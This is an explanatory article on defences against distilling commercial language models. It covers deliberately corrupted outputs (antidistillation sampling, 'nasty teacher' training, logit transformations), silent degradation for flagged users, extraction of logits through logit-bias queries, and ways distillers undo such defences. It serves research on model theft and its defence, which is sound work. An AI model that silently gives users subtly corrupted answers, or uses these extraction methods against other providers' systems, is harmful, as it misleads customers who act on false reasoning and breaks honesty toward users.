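# Deliberately corrupting model outputs to deter competitors from distilling them

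## How a model is copied from its outputs, and what a provider can alter

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies that build large language models routinely distil their own models into smaller ones that cost less to run. They object when a rival opens accounts, collects millions of the teacher's replies and trains a competing product on them without permission. In such cases, the company serving the teacher is the provider and the rival is the distiller.

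A provider has to reveal its model's answers to sell them, but it can alter them first. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this so that paying customers lose little but a "student" model trained on the answers performs worse. In September 2026, three US security agencies advised American AI companies to do something similar. Whether that advice is good depends first on what a student learns from the outputs of the model it copies, called the teacher.

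### Probabilities and text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it increases. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation repeats for the next position. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: Canberra with a logit of 5, Sydney with 2.4 and Paris with 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.925, 0.069 and 0.006. At temperature 2 they are about 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06.

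A student can train on the whole list of probabilities or only on the token that the sampler drew. Training on the list is the older method, which *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces to work by Hinton and colleagues on image classification in 2015. For language models, *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

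$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k}\sum_{i} T_k(i)\,\log\frac{T_k(i)}{S_k(i)}$$

$L$ is the length of the text, and $T_k(i)$ and $S_k(i)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token $i$ at position $k$. The inner sum, over the whole vocabulary, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Every position gives the student a lot of information. In the Australian example, it learns that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a much more likely mistake than Paris.

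A student trained on sampled text misses the second lesson. It receives only the string $y$ that the teacher wrote in reply to a prompt $x$, and training minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which raises the probability that the student $\pi$ gives to that string. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) calls this method hard distillation and the other soft distillation. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out that hard distillation has the advantage of showing the student a whole sequence of tokens, which is what the quality of a text depends on.

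Distillers of commercial models mostly have to work from text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, slightly overstates this limit in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* when he says that the technical form of distillation is impossible through a commercial interface because the interface does not expose the right information. Many closed models do return the teacher's probabilities for the tokens it sampled, according to *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026). In the example, that would be the single figure 0.925 for Canberra, which is more information than the word alone but much less than the full list of probabilities.

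A model's text outputs are enough to train another model usefully. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

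### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

Current models write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text in which they work through a problem, before they give a final answer. The trace is usually the valuable part for a distiller. The answer to a hard mathematical problem may be one number, and a student trained only on that number has to learn to get from question to answer in one step. The trace divides the solution into hundreds of small steps, each a next-token prediction that a weaker model has some chance of learning. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* writes the objective as a weighted sum, $\lambda_{\text{cot}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cot}} + \lambda_{\text{ans}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}$, with one term for the trace and one for the answer, so a distiller without the trace has only the answer term to train on.

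Experiments broadly support this. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that training directly on answers alone, or on answers with short summaries of the reasoning, was not very effective, but that hiding the trace does not remove the risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured a smaller gap in its own tests. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4 per cent on a programming benchmark, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent (Xu Chao, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 2026).

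It is less clear why students learn from traces than the small-steps explanation suggests. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) checked traces and final answers separately. Correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28 per cent of the test problems, and incorrect traces did not consistently lower the accuracy of the answers. A provider that slips false steps into the reasoning may therefore not harm the student as intended, since the student may be learning something that doesn't depend on the trace being correct.

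A competent distiller also doesn't train on everything it collects. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) worked with three small open models and raised the average score from 51.61 to 57.15 on a comparable amount of data by choosing which reasoning chains to train on and mixing in bare correct answers. Such selection is ordinary good practice, and it can also remove some of the outputs a provider has corrupted.

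### Who distils, and on what scale

The public figures come largely from one provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and a little over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three targeted Claude's strongest abilities, including reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories by correlating internet addresses and request metadata, and in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

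In Interconnects, Lambert estimated that these exchanges amounted to between 150 and 400 billion tokens of training data, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He attributed nearly all of it to MiniMax and Moonshot and thought DeepSeek's share was negligible. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of its training.

Seven months later the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese laboratories. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Not every exchange becomes a training example. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, accounted for more than 3 million exchanges and used most of them to clean up material it had already collected.

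In the same month, the US signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the knowledge of the Chinese government. The advisory is imprecise in places. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025.

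### How much of the progress distillation explains

Hardly anyone denies that distillation helps, but people disagree about how much of the rise of Chinese models it explains. The three agencies called it the core of the companies' development strategy, not a supplement. According to AsiaOne, a US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

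Sceptics argue that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows. Beren (2026), who works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself trains on other models' outputs, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled text mostly gives a student model its start, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The attempts have to be the model's own, because text from another model does not match what the student would write. DeepSeek showed early on that a laboratory can skip the distilled text, when it trained a version of R1 from a pretrained base by reinforcement learning alone. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, agrees that distillation is becoming less important, and adds that open research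 has found that the strongest available model is often not the best teacher. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for some laboratories if they could no longer get text to distil.

In Anthropic's own research, by contrast, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested. The two positions can be reconciled, because a batch of traces can greatly improve a particular student model even if the laboratory that trained it might have reached the same level a few months later without them. The benefit to a provider of corrupting the batch is roughly that delay, which none of these estimates measures. If Beren is right about where the gains come from, the benefit is smaller still, since later reinforcement learning would presumably repair part of the damage.

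Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique, while saying they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. Anthropic also calls it a widely used and legitimate method. It objects to covert campaigns run through fraud, and to students that acquire a teacher's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Lambert, in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, disputed this distinction between a normal method and an illicit use of it. The training method is the same in both cases, so a provider cannot tell from it whether a distiller is doing anything wrong.

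### One request on its way through the serving stack

Anthropic says it repeatedly saw prompts that cast the model as an expert data analyst and ask for insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Such a prompt and the model's reply pass through the serving stack, which is everything around the model's weights, including added prompts, classifiers, samplers, filters, and rewriters.

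Account checks come before any of these. The provider can see the account, payment method, network address and recent volume of use. It can ask for proof of identity, cap the number of requests or close the account. A classifier, a program that sorts requests, then checks the prompt for signs of extraction. If the classifier flags the prompt, the provider may block it, pass it to a weaker model and tell the user (a visible fallback), or have the later stages return a deliberately worse answer without telling the user (silent degradation).

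Next, the provider combines its own instructions with the user's to form the text that the teacher will process. An extra line in those instructions can steer the teacher towards a different answer or offer it tools that do not exist. The provider also owns the teacher's weights, which lie outside the serving stack, and can retrain the model beforehand so that its normal output makes poor training material.

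While the teacher generates text, the provider can shift the logits before the sampler uses them to choose each token. Once the reasoning trace is complete, the provider can deliver it, rewrite it, summarise it or withhold it. Claude's interface now returns summaries. The provider can also filter or rewrite the finished answer. If the reply includes log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities assigned to the chosen tokens, the provider can round them, falsify them or leave them out.

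*Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences in a similar way, by whether they act on the tokens, the model or the reasoning trace, and adds a fourth category for those that change how the model interacts with its user. Where the change is made matters a great deal to customers, because retraining the teacher affects everyone who uses it, whereas a change triggered by a classifier affects only the users it flags, rightly or wrongly.

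### Why refusing is hard

The analyst's prompt is harmless, and an accountant could have written it. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The provider has to answer each request individually, but the evidence of copying is in the pattern across requests and accounts.

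Distillers also hide their requests among those of ordinary users. They buy access through proxy services, which Chinese users call transfer stations. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the customers of transfer stations include professors, students, developers and hobbyists. Some stations sell logs of their customers' conversations to model makers, so a student's ordinary question can become training data without the student intending it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's replies as its own model's, and kept at least some of the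 exchanges for training. No classifier could identify those requests as distillation from their wording, because the customers who wrote them were not trying to distill Claude.

An open refusal gives the distiller useful feedback. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 differently worded requests to see which would get its reasoning out, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Corrupting outputs is appealing because a reply that looks normal but is subtly bad gives no such signal, and the distiller pays for it, stores it and perhaps trains on it. Even a distiller who only suspects corruption has to check outputs it might otherwise have trusted. But corruption has limits, which the agencies acknowledged when they wrote that distillers run quality checks designed to detect countermeasures. Refusal can also still help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation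 attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods, chiefly protecting reasoning and blocking attempts to extract it, had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent.

### Four aims under one name

"Defence against distillation" can mean making the copy worse, making it recognisable, withholding information, or refusing service. An argument for one of these aims often does not support another.

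Corruption in the strict sense means that the provider alters its outputs to make a student model trained on them perform worse. It succeeds if the student scores lower than it would have after training on unaltered outputs. The provider seldom sees the result because it cannot inspect what the distiller does with the outputs, an assumption *DistillGuard* (2026) makes in its evaluation of such defences.

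A provider can mark its outputs so that a student model trained on them is recognisable, though this does not make the student less capable. One option is a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that a detector with the key can find. Another is a canary, a unique item whose reappearance in another model shows where the training data came from. Both can support an accusation, but they will not deter a distiller who does not mind exposure.

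A provider withholds information when it leaves out material such as the full trace, the log-probabilities or the end of a long answer. People confuse this with corruption because both make the student model worse, but withholding does so by leaving it less to learn from, and what the customer does receive can be entirely accurate. A provider refuses service when it blocks the request or closes the account, and the customer knows this has happened.

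The differences are clearest when the provider mistakes an honest customer for a distiller. A customer who is refused can complain or go elsewhere, and one who gets a summary instead of a full trace can see that it is a summary. A good watermark has almost no effect on the reader. But a customer who receives a corrupted answer may believe it and act on it.

Researchers don't all classify these defenses the same way. *DistillGuard* groups modifying, corrupting and truncating replies into one family and excludes watermarks and query rejection from it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) distinguishes degrading the student model from watermarking but adapts one rewriting technique to both purposes, so the technique alone does not reveal the aim. Official statements can be just as hard to classify. In February Anthropic announced safeguards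 to make outputs less effective for illicit distillation without making the product worse for legitimate customers, which could describe either summarizing outputs or falsifying them. The three agencies were more explicit, telling providers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers.

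## Perturbing the probabilities from which words are drawn

The idea of falsifying probabilities to spoil copies of a model predates commercial chatbots and began with image classifiers. These return a probability for every class of object they are trained to recognize, for instance 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for fox and 0.03 for dog. The idea is harder to apply to language models, because their customers mostly see words drawn from the probabilities and not the probabilities themselves.

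### Poisoned predictions and nasty teachers

Early defences for classifiers gave the customer less information, by rounding the probabilities or returning only the highest ones. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tested the extreme case, in which the provider returns only the name of the most likely class, and found that this often had little effect. A copy trained on these labels lost 0.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, but 23.4 points on CUB200, which covers 200 species of bird.

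So they falsified the probabilities instead. A student learns by small corrections. For each training example, the training program computes the student's loss, a number that measures its error, and then the gradient of the loss, which shows how to shift the student's weights to reduce it. Orekondy and colleagues looked for a false list of probabilities $\tilde{y}$ that turns this correction as far as possible away from the one the true list $y$ would produce:

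$$\max_{\tilde{y}} \left\| \frac{G^{\top}\tilde{y}}{\|G^{\top}\tilde{y}\|} - \frac{G^{\top}y}{\|G^{\top}y\|} \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dist}(y,\tilde{y}) \le \epsilon$$

Each row of $G$ is the gradient of the student's log-probability for one class, and $\epsilon$ limits how far the returned probabilities may differ from the model's original ones. An optional extra condition keeps the most likely class the same, so a customer who reads only the label sees no change. The provider doesn't have the student, so it computes $G$ from a stand-in model. Surprisingly, an untrained stand-in with random weights worked best.

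The method treats each query separately and does not try to distinguish copiers from customers, so a copier gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. It consistently made the copies worse across six classifiers and four copying strategies. Their accuracy fell by 30 to 53 per cent on handwritten digits and 13 to 28 per cent on the birds, while the provider's accuracy fell by 1 to 2 per cent. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) later described a way to disturb the copier's gradients more strongly.

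Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, built the falsification into the model's weights. They called the result a nasty teacher. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(f_T) - \omega\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(f_T, f_A)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss of the teacher $f_T$, which keeps its answers right. The second term rewards the teacher for giving probabilities unlike those of $f_A$, a normal model trained beforehand. The weight $\omega$ sets the balance between the two terms. The resulting teacher still ranks the correct class first but also gives high scores to a few unrelated classes. For example, a picture of a bird may also score high for dog.

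On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the nasty teacher scored 77.42 per cent and the normal teacher 77.44. MobileNetV2, a small student, scored 69.12 per cent without a teacher, 73.11 with the normal teacher and 3.45 with the nasty one. Larger students lost much less accuracy. One with the same architecture as the teacher fell from 77.44 per cent to 74.81.

The collapse to 3.45 per cent overstates the damage, because a distiller who saw that score would discard the teacher's probabilities and train on ordinary labels, which gives 69 per cent. The defence therefore removes only an improvement of about four points, and most of that was recoverable. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, divided the nasty teacher's logits by a temperature of 50 or more, which flattens the false peaks and makes the low-scoring classes visible again, and then mixed in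 the correct label to restore the true peak. In their runs, the same small student reached 71.01 per cent, against 72.75 with an unprotected teacher. A second method did about as well. It trains a sequence of further models, each made to differ from the one before, and averages their outputs, which tends to reduce false peaks particular to one model.

Even without correct labels, flattening raised another student's accuracy from 64.41 to 74.17 per cent. The nasty teacher had distorted the relationships between classes without erasing them, so a distiller could recover much of the information by processing the outputs before training.

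### What log-probabilities gave away

Commercial interfaces to language models returned only the top of the list of probabilities. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that this was enough to reconstruct the rest. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five beside the token $R$ that normally comes first. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities that come back, then

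$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

because the sum in the softmax is the same for both tokens and cancels. Each query reveals four logits relative to $R$, so about 25,000 queries recover the whole list at one position for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

Carlini and colleagues used such lists to calculate the weights of a model's last layer. For less than \$20, they extracted that layer from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a mathematical symmetry that no such attack can remove. They estimated that extracting it from GPT-3.5 would cost under \$2,000 in queries. They saw no immediate practical use for a stolen layer, and nobody would build a distillation dataset this way, because it would take 25,000 queries per word. Still, the attack showed that a provider who returned five log-probabilities was in effect revealing all of them.

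OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Carlini and colleagues listed several possible fixes, including removing the bias setting, forbidding customers to combine it with log-probabilities, and adding noise, but did not say which company adopted which. Withholding log-probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack, because customers who could still bias tokens could find the logits by watching which token came out, using 3.7 queries per logit.

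These restrictions made soft distillation from a commercial model harder but did not hinder hard distillation, which needs only the text. A provider who wanted to corrupt the text by changing the probabilities needed a method whose effect would remain in the sampled text.

### Antidistillation sampling, step by step

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed that, as the teacher generates text, the provider slightly raise the probability of tokens that would harm a student and lower the probability of tokens that would help it. The difficulty is identifying these tokens.

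The provider first needs a way to measure harm to the student. Savani and colleagues set aside 30 per cent of a benchmark's training problems and had the teacher write reasoning traces for them. For a model with weights $\theta$, the downstream loss $\ell(\theta)$ is the average of $-\log p$ over these traces, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a trace. A student with a low downstream loss can predict good reasoning on problems it has not trained on, so the provider wants to raise that loss.

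It cannot compute the loss of a student it has never seen, so it uses a proxy student, a small open model with weights $\theta_P$. Suppose the teacher has written the text $x_{1:t}$ and the provider is considering token $v$ as the next one. If the proxy trained on that token alone, with a step of size $\eta$, its weights would become $\theta_P + \eta\,\nabla \log p(v \mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)$. The harm done by the token is the resulting change in the downstream loss:

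$$\Delta(v) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta\,\nabla \log p(v \mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

For a small step, calculus reduces this to an inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they oppose each other:

$$\Delta(v) \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla\ell(\theta_P),\; \nabla\log p(v \mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\big\rangle$$

A token scores above zero if the weight change that makes it more probable also makes the proxy worse at the protected task.

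Computed directly, this would need a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, at every position of every reply. Savani and colleagues avoided the cost by reading the inner product the other way round. It is also the rate at which the log-probability of $v$ changes when the proxy's weights move in the direction $\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$. That direction doesn't depend on $v$ or on the text so far, so the provider can compute it once, in advance. It then estimates the rate for all tokens together by moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ each way and comparing the results, a technique called finite differences:

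$$\hat\Delta(\cdot) = \frac{\log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t};\,\theta_P + \epsilon\nabla\ell(\theta_P)) - \log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t};\,\theta_P - \epsilon\nabla\ell(\theta_P))}{2\epsilon}$$

In effect, the provider runs two copies of the proxy, one made slightly worse at the task and one made slightly better. A token gets a positive score if the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the better copy does.

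Finally, the provider adds the scores to the teacher's own log-probabilities and samples the next token from the resulting probabilities $P$:

$$\log P(v) = \frac{\log p(v \mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(v) - \log Z$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the teacher's weights, $\tau$ is the temperature and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The strength $\lambda$ absorbs the step size $\eta$, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary sampling. Some watermarks shift the same probabilities for a different purpose.

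Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, and the adjustments $\lambda\hat\Delta$ are −0.5, +0.5 and 0. Adding an adjustment to a log-probability multiplies the probability by the exponential of that adjustment, so the new weights are $0.6 \times e^{-0.5} \approx 0.364$, $0.3 \times e^{0.5} \approx 0.495$ and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 0.959, gives about 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10, so the token the teacher ranked second is now the most likely. Halving the adjustments would give about 0.49, 0.40 and 0.10, and the first token would remain the most likely. Doubling them would give about 0.19, 0.72 and 0.09.

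The same adjustments have little effect where the teacher gives one token nearly all the probability. If the three tokens start at 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the most likely one still has about 0.95 afterwards. This is how most of the teacher's answers can stay intact. Digits in a sum tend to be nearly certain, whereas the wording between them leaves many options, so the damage is concentrated in the wording. The protection is only partial, since a trace has hundreds of positions and each odd token becomes part of the context for the next.

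The formula only approximates the harm a provider cares about. It considers a single training step on a proxy model, whereas a real distiller takes thousands of steps and trains a different model. It also uses the loss on held-out traces as a stand-in for the accuracy of the student's answers. Only experiments can show whether the scores carry over to a real student.

### What it did to the teacher and the student

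In the main experiment, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, from a different model family. Savani and colleagues used three benchmarks: GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (harder competition problems), and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

"Antidistillation Sampling" compares its method with raising the temperature. This is a sensible baseline because any procedure that makes the teacher worse will probably make its students worse too, and raising the temperature is an easy way to do that. The fair comparison is between students whose teachers have lost the same amount of accuracy. In one such comparison, high-temperature traces still improved the student by about 30 points, while antidistillation traces made it about 6 points worse.

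The results that matter most in practice are those where the teacher loses little accuracy. When the teacher's accuracy fell from 90 to 89 per cent, the student's fell from 65 to 56, while an equal loss caused by temperature did not hurt the student at all. This trade favours the provider, but a student at 56 per cent has probably kept most of what it gained from distilling. The effect also varied across the three benchmarks, with students losing roughly 10, 20 and 3 points when the teacher lost five. Lowering the student's accuracy by 30 points meant lowering the teacher's by about 15, which no company would accept for paying customers.

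Two checks support the proposed mechanism. In one, Savani and colleagues randomly shuffled the scores among the tokens and flipped some of their signs, which kept the disturbance the same size but made the scores uninformative. This version was less effective, so the harm does not come from noise alone. In the other, they tracked the student's loss during training. It fell as usual on the poisoned traces but rose on the held-out traces, so learning from the poisoned traces was making the student worse at the task. A distiller who monitored only the training loss would not notice the problem.

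The method also worked when all the models came from the Llama family, and when all came from the Qwen family. However, these models were all much smaller than commercial ones. Other researchers have since re-tested the method.

The proxy has to run twice for every token the teacher generates. It was about half the teacher's size, so sampling took roughly twice the computation. A smaller proxy would need less. Computing the derivative exactly instead of by finite differences gave similar results but ran about eight times slower, because it could not use the fast attention software that current models depend on.

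### What the damaged traces look like

In the published examples, the damage becomes more visible as $\lambda$ increases. At a setting where the teacher answered 82 per cent of problems correctly, it worked out how much more money a girl named Betty needs for a \$100 wallet. Its reasoning is clear and almost normal, and its answer, \$5, is right. It makes one false start, "1000 minus 95", which it corrects immediately. Towards the end it calls the girl "Stingy Betty" for no reason and inserts the word "beverage" before repeating the answer.

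At 71 per cent accuracy, the trace for a problem about a painter's sales opens with scattered words such as "fiber" and "XML-Rpc". It then contains a refusal to help with painting charges because its main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, followed by an orderly solution with the correct total of \$1,200. At 28 per cent, the trace for a problem about jaguars, snakes, birds and beetles contains long runs of "Rodents", repeated Chinese characters and remarks about alcohol, but still reaches the correct answer, 1,080. High-temperature sampling at a similar accuracy also produced mostly incoherent text, so the garbling is partly a general effect of badly degrading the teacher.

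These examples suggest that the corruption is easiest to notice at the settings that harm the student most. At mild settings, a customer might mistake an occasional strange word for a glitch, and a distiller might keep the trace. At strong settings, anyone who reads the trace can tell that something is wrong, and a simple filter for gibberish would remove it before training.

### Falsifying the logits themselves

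Antidistillation sampling changes which tokens the student sees, but some students train on complete lists of probabilities instead. For that case, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, 2026) use a learned matrix to transform the teacher's logits before the provider releases anything.

They started from a question in information theory: how much does a list of logits tell the student beyond the correct word? The texts "The capital of Australia is" and "Australia's parliament sits in" have the same best continuation, Canberra, but different runners-up, and a student learns from the difference. Let $X$ be the text so far, $Y$ the correct next token and $Z$ the logits. The conditional mutual information $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about $X$ to someone who already knows $Y$. Fang and colleagues tried to make it small. Since the logits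 depend on the text alone, it splits into two parts:

$$I(X;Z\mid Y) = I(X;Z) - I(Z;Y)$$

The provider should therefore make the logits less informative about the context and more informative about the correct token. If the logits indicated only the correct token, the quantity would be zero, and a student model would learn no more from them than from the text.

The transformed logits are $Z' = MZ$, where $M$ is the identity matrix plus a low-rank correction that adds about 0.1 per cent to the number of parameters. Fang and colleagues prove that such a transformation can never increase $I(X;Z\mid Y)$. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The quantity stays exactly the same if $M$ has an inverse, as an identity matrix with a small correction usually does, and a distiller who learned $M$ could then undo it. What matters in practice is how they train the matrix. They minimise

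$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \cos(g, g')$$

where the first term keeps the correct token likely, $g$ is the gradient that a proxy student would get from the original logits, and $g'$ is the one it gets from the transformed logits. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, and training brought it down to about −0.2, an angle of some 102 degrees. This is the aim of *Prediction Poisoning* again, seven years later and on a much larger vocabulary. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that turning the gradient reduces the information they set out to reduce.

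They tested the matrix on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models against four soft distillation methods, with students that also trained on the benchmark's correct answers. The matrix worked best against a Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. The student scored 58.83 per cent when trained on the correct answers alone, 62.93 with the original logits added and 50.95 with the transformed logits instead. On the harder MATH problems, a student with 3 billion parameters scored 50.8 per cent with the original logits, 44.0 with the transformed ones and 49.4 without the teacher. The teacher's own score fell from 53.8 to 50.4, a drop that Fang and colleagues call marginal but that is half as large as the student's.

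Some students still benefited from distillation. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 68.39 per cent without the teacher and between 70.20 and 71.65 per cent with the transformed logits, depending on the distillation method. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) had earlier used the same quantity to protect neural networks. It counts a model as undistillable only if no student, using any logit-based method, can beat a comparable student trained without the teacher on slightly softened labels. The Qwen result suggests that the matrix would not meet this strict standard. The defence also worked better against the proxy models used to train it, which lost an average of 8.79 points on GSM8K, than against unfamiliar students, which lost 4.52.

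The experiments give the distiller the full list of logits at every position, which commercial interfaces do not offer. A provider worried about soft distillation can decline to return log-probabilities without making its model less accurate. The matrix therefore makes sense mainly for a provider whose customers insist on log-probabilities.

### Changing the random numbers instead

*Prediction Poisoning*, antidistillation sampling and the learned matrix all distort the outputs that honest customers receive, at least slightly. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* leaves the probabilities unchanged and manipulates the random numbers the sampler uses to draw words.

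To answer the earlier question about Australia's capital, the sampler in effect draws a number between 0 and 1. It writes Canberra if the number is below 0.925, Sydney if it is between 0.925 and 0.994, and Paris if it is higher. Normally each reply uses fresh random numbers. Under this method, the provider sorts queries by meaning into many groups, called buckets, and counts each account's queries in each bucket. The bucket and the count determine a seed, from which a secret generator produces the random numbers for the reply. Every account's third question about quadratic equations therefore gets the same random numbers. If those questions are worded similarly, the replies will tend to be similar.

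"Lossless" means that, within a single account, each reply follows exactly the distribution that the unaltered model would have used for that query, and successive replies are independent of one another. A customer with one account could not detect the method even by asking the same question a thousand times, because each repetition gets a new seed. The provider has not made any reply worse, though some replies may still be bad and the distiller may still lose something.

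The defence assumes that the distiller runs many accounts, each with a limited number of queries, and uses them to copy one narrow ability, so that the queries fall into few buckets. In the simplest version, with no prompts, $K$ accounts that make $T$ requests each would normally collect $KT$ independent samples. With shared random numbers, they collect the same $T$ samples $K$ times. The gap between a student's error on its training data and its error on new data shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of independent samples, so the bound on this gap grows by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$. With 50 accounts and 20,000 requests each, the distiller pays for a million samples but gets only 20,000 different ones, and the bound grows about sevenfold.

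With real prompts, the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{NT}$, where $N$ is the number of buckets the task covers, so the defence helps substantially only if $N$ is much smaller than $K$. The proof also assumes that similar prompts with the same random numbers give similar outputs. This is plausible for images but a strong assumption for text, where one different word early in a reply can change everything after it.

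The language experiments used a large Qwen3.5 model as the teacher, with its reasoning mode turned off. The teacher wrote nine rephrasings of each training problem, and the students trained on its answers to all ten versions. Prompts in the same bucket shared a seed 70 per cent of the time, which simulated imperfect sorting.

| Benchmark and student | Before distillation | Ordinary sampling | Shared random numbers |
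|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59 | 73.39 | 62.72 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70 | 73.16 | 60.13 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54 | 28.18 | 22.47 |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20 | 32.66 | 27.57 |
| HumanEval (programming), Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70 | 71.95 | 65.20 |

All five students did worse than under ordinary sampling, by 5 to 13 points, and all five still gained a great deal from the teacher. On GSM8K the Llama student kept 19 of its 30 points. (The paper's text puts the remaining gain at 11.2, which does not match its own scores.)

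In the image experiments, sharing had to be nearly complete before it harmed the student much. The experiments used FID, a distance between generated and real pictures that is lower for better models. A student trained on independent samples scored 8.50. The score rose to 9.20 when 70 per cent of the variance in the random numbers was shared and 70 per cent of the queries reached the right bucket. It rose to 21.09 when both figures were 90 per cent, and to 29.8 with perfect sharing.

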